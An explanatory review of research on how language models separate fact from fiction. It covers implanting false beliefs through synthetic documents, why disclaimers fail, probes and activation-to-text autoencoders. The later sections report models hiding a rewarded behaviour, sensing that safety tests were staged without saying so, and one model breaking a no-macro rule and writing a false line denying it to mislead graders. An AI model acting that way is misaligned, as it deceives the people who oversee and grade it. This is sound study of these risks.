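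They judged the depth of the resulting belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that someone had finetuned it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they tested whether probes classified the claim as true.

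Most implanted claims passed the first two tests. Telling the model in a prompt to accept a claim also affected related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. The most implausible claims were fragile even after finetuning. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

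An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same when the claim was only in the prompt, although the model gave up such claims easily. Like some earlier truth probes, it may therefore have detected the answer the model was about to give.

Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. Since some of the implanted claims were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

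| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the stricter probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for 3 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly |
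| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

The claims that stayed internally distinct were thus mainly those that conflicted with a lot of other knowledge. This does not prove that the model disbelieved them. One component of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model represented the implanted claims somewhat like suppositions. But another responded to how normal a text seemed, so the probe may have been detecting the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

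### Adding a disclaimer

In the most direct test of the learning claim, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, a longer preamble also identified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. A more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

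When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial, yet training on them changed its answers. So for plausible claims, the learning claim describes these models fairly well.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the models from absorbing the claims when they replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation began with a system prompt that gave the false account, labeled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers tested the model without this prompt, it answered as if it had never learned the claim. The same instruction to pretend weakened belief when used with documents, but did not always prevent it.

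Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model treat the conversations as role-play, so that training changed how it plays a part but not its ordinary answers. This fits the evidence from conversations in which a model's answers follow its assigned role. A simpler possibility is that the system prompt already contained the false account, so the model could predict much of each training answer from the prompt and had less need to store the claim in its parameters. The longer preamble on the documents also summarised the false account and had little effect, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although a summary helps less with predicting a whole document than with predicting a short answer. Training on the same conversations and account, without the instruction to pretend, would help to separate the two explanations.

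### Editing the gradients

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tried much stronger labels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Several sentences before and after each document stated that nothing in it had happened. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The others described an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. When Penman asked the model about the claims after training it on the labelled documents, only about 9 percent of its answers treated them as false or fictional.

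| Documents about | Without labels | With labels | Without labels, gradients edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| The dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The labels made almost no difference overall. An answer counted as accepting the claim even if it only added a consistent detail, such as opening hours for the dentist. The paper gives no scores for the model before training. Part of the low result for invented subjects may therefore come from the model's tendency to make up answers about unfamiliar names.

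The last column shows the effect of a learned module that Penman calls Goggles. In ordinary finetuning, a document produces a gradient, which is used to update the model's parameters. Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to the gradient before the update, based on the model's activations, the original gradient and what the model has learned so far. Penman used it with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that finetuning adjusts while the original ones stay fixed.

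To train the module, Penman first showed the original Qwen a passage, told it that the content was fictional and recorded its answers to questions. For instance, Qwen would call a polymer fictional and then describe it. Next, Penman trained a fresh adapter through the module on documents without that label, compared its answers with the recorded ones and used the differences to adjust the module. A second set of questions, unrelated to the documents, kept the module from changing the model's other answers. After repeating this on about 4,000 subjects, Penman froze the module and used it on new documents.

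Models trained through the module flagged claims as fictional about 91 percent of the time. This figure appears to combine two versions. The results in the table average 88 percent, and a version that taught the model to attribute the content to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, averaged 95 percent. Scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within the margin of error of the original model's.

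The experimenter chooses which documents pass through the module, and the module marks all of them as fictional, so it does not detect fiction itself. The experiment shows that Qwen's parameters can store a claim together with its fictional status, so the labels did not fail for lack of room to store that information. The evidence comes from one small base model, with training limited to an adapter rather than all the parameters. The module also stopped working when Penman trained the adapter at a lower learning rate than the one used during the module's training.

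### Effects on other judgements

Training on a false claim can also change how a model judges things that the documents never mentioned. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers asked models based on Qwen3-8B whether a named thing was real or fictional and began the answer with "It is". They then calculated

p(e) = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

from the probabilities of the two possible next words. The separation score is the average of p for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones. The fall in this score after training could mean that the models had begun to doubt real things or to accept fictional ones. The separate averages settle this.

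| | p for real things | p for fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities, original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented entities, after training on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Known fiction, original model | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Known fiction, after training on one false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |

Nearly all of the change came from the models accepting nonexistent things as real, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. Synthetic documents often support their central claim with made-up experts and institutes, so the models may have learned that an unfamiliar name in a confident text belongs to something real. The models were less likely to start treating known fiction, such as Hogwarts, as real, probably because their original training text contained many statements that it is fictional.

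The researchers also tested whether the models still represented the implanted claim as false. They used the Jacobian lens to find the ten words that a model's activations most strongly suggested, then counted words like "false" and "mistaken" among them. The original Qwen averaged 0.534 such words just after reading a false claim in its prompt and 0.007 after a true one. Models each finetuned on a single false claim averaged 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for false claims that the researchers had implanted in other models.

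Finetuning therefore seems to have removed the internal sign of falsity for the implanted claim. The sign remained for other falsehoods, though it was weaker. If the models had only learned to repeat the implanted claim while still representing it as false, the sign should have remained for that claim too.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* suggests that training on false claims may have a still broader effect, reducing how well a truth probe separates obviously true statements from obviously false ones. In Llama-3 8B, the probe gave the true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than the false ones. After synthetic document finetuning on one of three false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left it at 0.88 or 0.89. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject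 matter may account for much of the effect. The test used only 40 statements.

### Why a label can fail in training

Penman suggests that a label may fail because it makes up so little of the training text. A one-sentence disclaimer has about 20 tokens, while one of Slocum and colleagues' documents has about 500. If the same sentence opens every document, the model also soon learns to predict it almost perfectly, and the sentence itself then contributes little to learning. But length cannot be the main reason, because a preamble of several sentences worked no better in those experiments, and a six-character tag was enough in the experiment with two sources.

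A better explanation is that using the disclaimer did not help the models predict the training text. In the experiment with two sources, a model that treated the unreliable source as accurate did worse on the questions in the first stage. Slocum and colleagues' documents carried no such penalty, because a model that stores "cakes bake at 450°F" as a fact predicts the next recipe just as well as one that stores it as a claim found in false documents.

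Two other results support this explanation. Penman trained a model simultaneously on the false documents and on answers that treated their claims as fictional. The model then flagged the Sheeran claim 95 percent of the time and the dentist claim 100 percent of the time, without gradient editing. In the opposite direction, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false. It placed each claim in a special tag before its documents, which treated whatever was in the tag as true.

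Afterwards, this model's count of falsity words was close to zero when it read simple false statements inside the tag, and about 0.3 when it read the same statements without the tag. The model had learned to treat the tag as a sign of truth because doing so helped it predict the documents that followed.

This explains why training allows a model to ignore a disclaimer but not why the model believes the claim. One possible reason is that a general change, such as raising the probability of "450" after any mention of baking cakes, is easier to learn than one that applies only after a disclaimer. None of these experiments tested that directly.

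Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a label's ordinary meaning is enough. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", which appeared often in Pythia's pretraining data. The meaning of "not" affected what the model learned, but only superficially. The model did better on "is" definitions when asked directly for the name behind a string, but not when asked about the person, such as where they had lived.

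Models also make mistakes with labels that are right in front of them, so the contrast between reading and training is not absolute. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told Gemma and Qwen models which of four answers a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. If it is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly, Bayes' rule changes the log-odds of the chosen answer by

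log [3r / (1 − r)]

This is zero at 25 percent reliability and negative below that, so below 25 percent the models should have moved away from the chosen answer. Instead, both moved toward it, even at a stated reliability of 0 percent.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two possible causes of such errors. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly but not apply that judgement. When models rated each source before reading its claim, how far they changed their answers correlated at only 0.089 with an outside measure of the source's reliability, but at 0.46 with their own ratings. So when the sources were in the prompt, much of the error came from misjudging their reliability. Models trained on documents with disclaimers, by contrast, judged correctly when asked but did not apply that judgement.

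### From finetuning to pretraining

These experiments finetuned models that had already finished pretraining, and most used thousands of documents that repeated one claim. In pretraining, a false claim is usually a tiny part of the text, and other documents may contradict it. It also has more time to interact with everything else the model learns. Finetuning results may therefore overstate or understate what happens in pretraining.

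In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to pretraining conditions. They continued training Llama and Gemma models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, using a mixture of 95 percent web text and 5 percent documents about invented events. These documents resembled news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other ordinary web text. The models became better at answering questions about the events, including questions that a strong model could not answer without the documents. They learned more from varied documents than from plain lists of the same facts.

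This shows that models can absorb fiction even when it makes up only a small part of the training data. But the documents avoided fantasy and gave little sign that they were fictional, so a careful human reader might have believed them too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also caution that some of the improvement may come from learning what the invented events are generally like rather than learning particular facts.

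Qwen3-8B did not simply absorb well-known fiction as fact during pretraining. Its training text almost certainly mentioned Hogwarts many times, yet the original model gave known fictional things an average probability of only 0.002 of being real. That text presumably also included reviews and encyclopedia articles that describe Hogwarts as fictional, and a model that treated the school as real would predict them badly. The finetuning experiments with disclaimers lacked this kind of penalty. A realistic novel that nobody has discussed online would better test whether a novel's own signs of fiction are enough to keep a model from learning its contents as fact.

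Pretraining could also teach models which sources to trust, as in the experiment with two tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles, which help to predict other texts better than posts on the forum 4chan do. But *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining documents normally come without information about their source. Models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Some researchers have trained small models with each document's web domain attached, which makes the source explicit.

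Slocum and colleagues found little sign that pretraining had taught Llama to favour reputable sources. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. The implanted beliefs were about equally strong in every case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat on some tests, but this changed much more of the text than changing the attributions did. These results concern how names within a document affect learning, so they don't show whether Llama would learn less from a document written like a forum post or a fairy tale.

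The most direct way to study the effect of fiction in pretraining is to compare models trained with and without it. Roland and So did this with two versions of BERT, an early language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained each version on 2 billion words, using only Wikipedia for one and 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels for the other.

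| Text with hidden words | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

Adding novels to the training data greatly improved predictions about novels and slightly worsened those about Wikipedia. The model trained with novels was also trained on a quarter less of Wikipedia, which may explain the slight decline. Even on Wikipedia articles, it was better at predicting pronouns and words such as "could" and "would", but worse at predicting some personal names. When the researchers had the models write sentences, the one trained with novels produced dialogue in about half of its sentences, while the other wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions.

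Training on the novels evidently taught BERT how people speak and think in stories without ruining its predictions about encyclopedia text. This is expected if a model benefits from inferring what kind of text it is reading. But Roland and So did not ask either model about facts, so their experiment cannot show whether the second model took anything in the novels to be true.

Stories can influence a model without making it believe them. Some AI developers and researchers train models on synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, hoping the models will come to resemble those systems. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative online post, argues that a capable model would recognise the documents as fabricated, partly because no other text refers to them, and might then learn to distrust its developers. The post cites the experiment with two tags as evidence that models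 treat documents differently according to their quality.

A critic replied that there was no evidence for this resentment and that Slocum and colleagues had found that the apparent source made little difference. The author answered that those experiments were far too small to settle the question. By the author's account, alignment pretraining uses 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' experiments and perhaps 2 million in the one with two tags. Another commenter doubted that a model would recognise the documents as fabricated during pretraining. The commenter thought a model could plausibly recall them in detail later, but saw no reason it would single them out from the other synthetic documents it had trained on by then.

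The critic also recommended telling the model that the stories are synthetic and doubted that this would make them less effective. This is plausible, since a story can serve as an example even if no one believes it happened. The experiments with disclaimers do not settle the question, because they tested whether models believe a claim, not whether they imitate a character.

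## What deployed systems say and what their activations show

Most people know language models only through chatbots' answers. Many people cite wrong answers as evidence for the representation claim, and *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) contains many of them.

### Correcting a user's beliefs

Suzgun and colleagues began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half stated facts, and the other half were made false by changing a key detail. The researchers turned these sentences into 13,000 questions and put them to 24 models. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, even when X is false, because the question is about what the user believes.

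*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, the paper's senior author, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes is in use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth.

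The averages in Nature Asia's summary show where the problem lies:

| | Models released since GPT-4o (May 2024) | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Loss when the user's own belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Loss when another person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

These results are poor evidence for the representation claim, because the models corrected mainly false beliefs. Dolan also reports that the newer models recognised other people's false beliefs 95 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for the user's. They can therefore distinguish what someone else believes from what is true, but they often fail to do so when the believer is the user.

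Zou thinks the models lack a consistent picture of the user. Another explanation is that they habitually correct people. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a business school lecturer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, describes the error as a premature fact check. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect the cause is training that puts accuracy and helpfulness first.

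Some other failures look more like gaps in understanding. Nobody can know something false, yet most models rarely detected the contradiction in questions based on the premise that someone did. Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 percent. Dolan presents this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but a person might also hear "really" as an invitation to reconsider.

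### Telling a model not to check facts

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested the habit explanation on ten open models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. The researchers had another model classify 9,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. In about 43 percent of the samples, the models checked whether the claim was true, which the question did not require. When the claim was false, the models answered correctly in 25 percent of those samples and 76 percent of the rest.

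The researchers then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. The table gives the averages for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Fact-checking | Right answers, false beliefs | Right answers, true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| Required | 37.2% | 84.4% |
| Permitted | 56.8% | 87.1% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% | 94.5% |

A one-sentence instruction raised the models' scores by 32 percentage points, which suggests that they can represent a user's false belief. But the right answer in this test is always "yes", so the instruction might only have made the models more agreeable. Changing the order of the options made little difference, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes".

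Two other results support the habit explanation. With "I seriously doubt that X", the models did worse when X was true. Fact-checking would produce this pattern, because someone who doubts a true claim is the one who needs correcting. The researchers also weakened Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its recognition of false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at judging false claims to be false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. A general drift toward "yes" would have lowered the second figure more. But the other nine models changed little or got slightly worse.

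Newer models were not always better. With "yes" listed first and no instruction, Gemma 3 27B recognised 97 percent of false beliefs, while the more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B recognised 33 percent. An instruction not to fact-check raised Qwen's figure to 96 percent. The study included no closed frontier models.

### Claims that a speaker does not vouch for

People rarely label a text as fact or opinion, but their phrasing often shows how strongly they commit to it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such phrasing. They replaced the right answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one and expressed the resulting falsehoods in 19 ways. They asked 18 open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters about both the original fact and the falsehood. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the fact and accepted the falsehood.

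Hedged claims, counterfactuals and statements such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the forms less likely to persuade the models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were among the more persuasive. A careful reader would weigh these forms in roughly the same way. But the models were also persuaded more often by sentences phrased as if for a small child, though that style is no evidence about France. Larger models and those finetuned to follow instructions were harder to persuade.

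*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it.

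The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, whether what a speaker named Robin said made sense. With reasoning on, models accepted the odd sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading from a worksheet. The worksheet raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points. It did not raise acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin was not reading. Most of these models thus distinguish words that a speaker means from words that the speaker only recites, which is also part of understanding an actor or a narrator.

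They may do so by applying a rule they have read about, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker of each sentence might be in. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. For example, the models answered that they would not say the odd sentence if they disbelieved something their evidence supported, but that a speaker in that position might.

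### Answering questions about invented concepts

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that models treated fiction as real even though they could often recognise it as fiction. One model made up a concept, for example in physics, wrote a multiple-choice question that treated it as real, and marked one of the four options as correct. A second model then tried to answer the question without any other information. The study used 8,840 questions and 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

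Choosing at random would give 25 percent correct answers, but the models averaged 54 percent. They averaged 86 percent when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the second model never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse. In the questions based on a paragraph, the option marked correct was often the longest, but this explained only part of the models' success, so they were evidently good at guessing what another model would make up.

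To test whether the models treated the concepts as real, Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option saying that the concept does not exist. They also asked the models directly whether each paragraph described a real concept. The models identified fiction much more often when asked directly than by choosing the fifth option. The researchers conclude that models can recognise fiction but often fail to use that ability when answering questions.

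The comparison is not quite fair, because the models saw a whole paragraph with the direct question but only a short question with the fifth option. The main experiment also told the models to answer with only a letter, and a person can answer quiz questions about Hogwarts without believing it exists. Even so, Claude 3 Opus declined to answer more than half of the questions written without a paragraph. Most of the open models in Brzezinka's 2026 tests still answered questions about invented names.

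### Satire and hoaxes repeated as fact

Chatbots have also presented jokes and hoaxes to the public as fact. The model may have learned the false claim in training, or a search engine may have added text from a web page to the model's prompt (retrieval). Only errors learned in training bear on the learning claim.

In May 2024, people asked Google how many rocks they should eat. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, answered that "you should eat at least one small rock per day". The advice came from the satirical website The Onion, but the summary cited another site that had copied the article without The Onion's name, the clearest sign that it was satire (The Journal, 2024). In its account of the episode, also titled *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged a weakness in interpreting satire and added that hardly any web pages discuss the question seriously.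 The model had summarised a page that the search supplied, and nothing suggests that training had taught it to recommend eating rocks.

A hoax by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain relied even more clearly on retrieval. On a personal website, Germain published an article ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first at a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Developers do not retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. Claude was not fooled, according to a reprint of Germain's article, Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke.

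The case of bixonimania is harder to classify. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition, supposedly linked to blue light from screens. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper states that it is made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

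In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström mainly blames training data, in particular Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. The first answers more likely came from web search, because they appeared at most a few months after the first posts, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Later answers could have come from either training data or web search. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would have helped to identify the source, but Osmanovic Thunström does not describe such a test.

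Other researchers had also cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed journal, evidently without reading it closely, which made the condition look somewhat more credible. If a search tool passed on only an excerpt, the model might never have received the sentence admitting the hoax. If some models learned about bixonimania in training, the result would resemble the finetuning experiments in which disclaimers did little to stop models from treating plausible claims as true.

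### What an answer leaves open

Mistakes like these cannot rule out an internal distinction. If someone presents an invented story as real, a model might treat it as real because it does not internally represent the story as invented, or because it does but was trained to accept the user's premise. The reply could be the same in both cases, so analyzing it would not show whether the model makes the distinction.

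Correct answers are also inconclusive. If a model reliably gives different answers about real and fictional things, something inside it must differ between the two cases, but that could be a signal for unfamiliar names or a memorised rule like the one about Moore's sentences. A follow-up question such as "Was that story invented?" can prompt the model to go back over the clues and combine them, so its reply does not show what it had represented while processing the story. This test also assumes that the model answers honestly.

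### Turning activations into text

Developers can look inside the models they deploy, which are much stronger than the open models in most probing studies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and the Jacobian lens used for the counts of falsity words lists single words.

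It consists of two finetuned copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original vector. Calling its attempt ĥ, training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor has no other information about h, so the verbalizer can reduce the loss only by putting information about the vector into the text. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

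FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error was 0.3, the fraction would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first finetuned both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during further training. They found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

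The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, Opus's original behaviour was fragile and did not recur when they tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

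In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and that it registered the mismatch when it wrote the number. A separate method, which traces how individual features of the activations contribute to an output, also found the earlier calculation. The model thus internally distinguished the tool's result from its own answer.

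### Registering that a scenario is staged

Safety tests often place a model in a fictional situation without telling it that the situation is fictional. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

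To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model check whether it referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this grader 97 percent of the time. A single positive explanation was enough for a transcript to count as aware. This rule makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, then

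1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

so about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The results for ordinary use are therefore an important comparison. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, two counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.

The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it might be in a test. Stated suspicion exceeded 5 percent only on the blackmail evaluation. There, awareness appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's responses, partly because the explanations came from only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Even tokens right next to a stated suspicion produced explanations that did not mention it. The method can evidently miss awareness, so its rates are useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

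A test can contain real facts or invented events, so recognizing a test is different from recognizing fiction. Nine of the 16 evaluations measure ability, for example with questions about real chemistry. The blackmail scenario is closer to fiction because Kyle and the affair do not exist. The grader looked for references to testing in both cases, so the overall figures do not show how often Opus registered that events were invented.

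Nobody can directly observe what the model has registered, so the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness changed as expected when they steered the model. They calculated a steering direction by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a similar prompt that did not. Steering along this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the opposite way lowered it. They also reanalysed transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, which had used the same kind of steering on nine safety evaluations. On six of these, the model had shown almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both the measured awareness and the awareness the model stated.

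In a further check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, contains a related example from training. The task prohibited macros, short programs that automate steps, but the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Explanations of the model's activations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model's written output never mentioned this. If the explanations were accurate, the model internally represented its own statement as false while writing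 it.

### When the explanations are made up

The explanations that natural language autoencoders produce often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compare the explanations with the texts given to Opus, and a substantial share of the claims were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. More training did not make false claims noticeably rarer.

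These checks work only for claims about the text, because no right answer is available for checking a claim that the model "thinks" a scenario is staged. The verbalizer's first training may also encourage such claims, since the instructions for the Opus 4.5 summaries were to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer more than the activation contains. For example, it could guess that the scene is a safety test from an activation that encodes only an engineer, an affair and an AI system.

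The results from more realistic prompts do not rule this out, since rewriting a prompt also removes the features that would lead to such a guess. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because the evaluation prompts stayed the same and the readings still changed when the researchers steered along a direction they had found without the autoencoder. Linear probes might also detect unspoken awareness, and because they are much simpler than a second language model, they have less capacity to add information that the activations do not contain.
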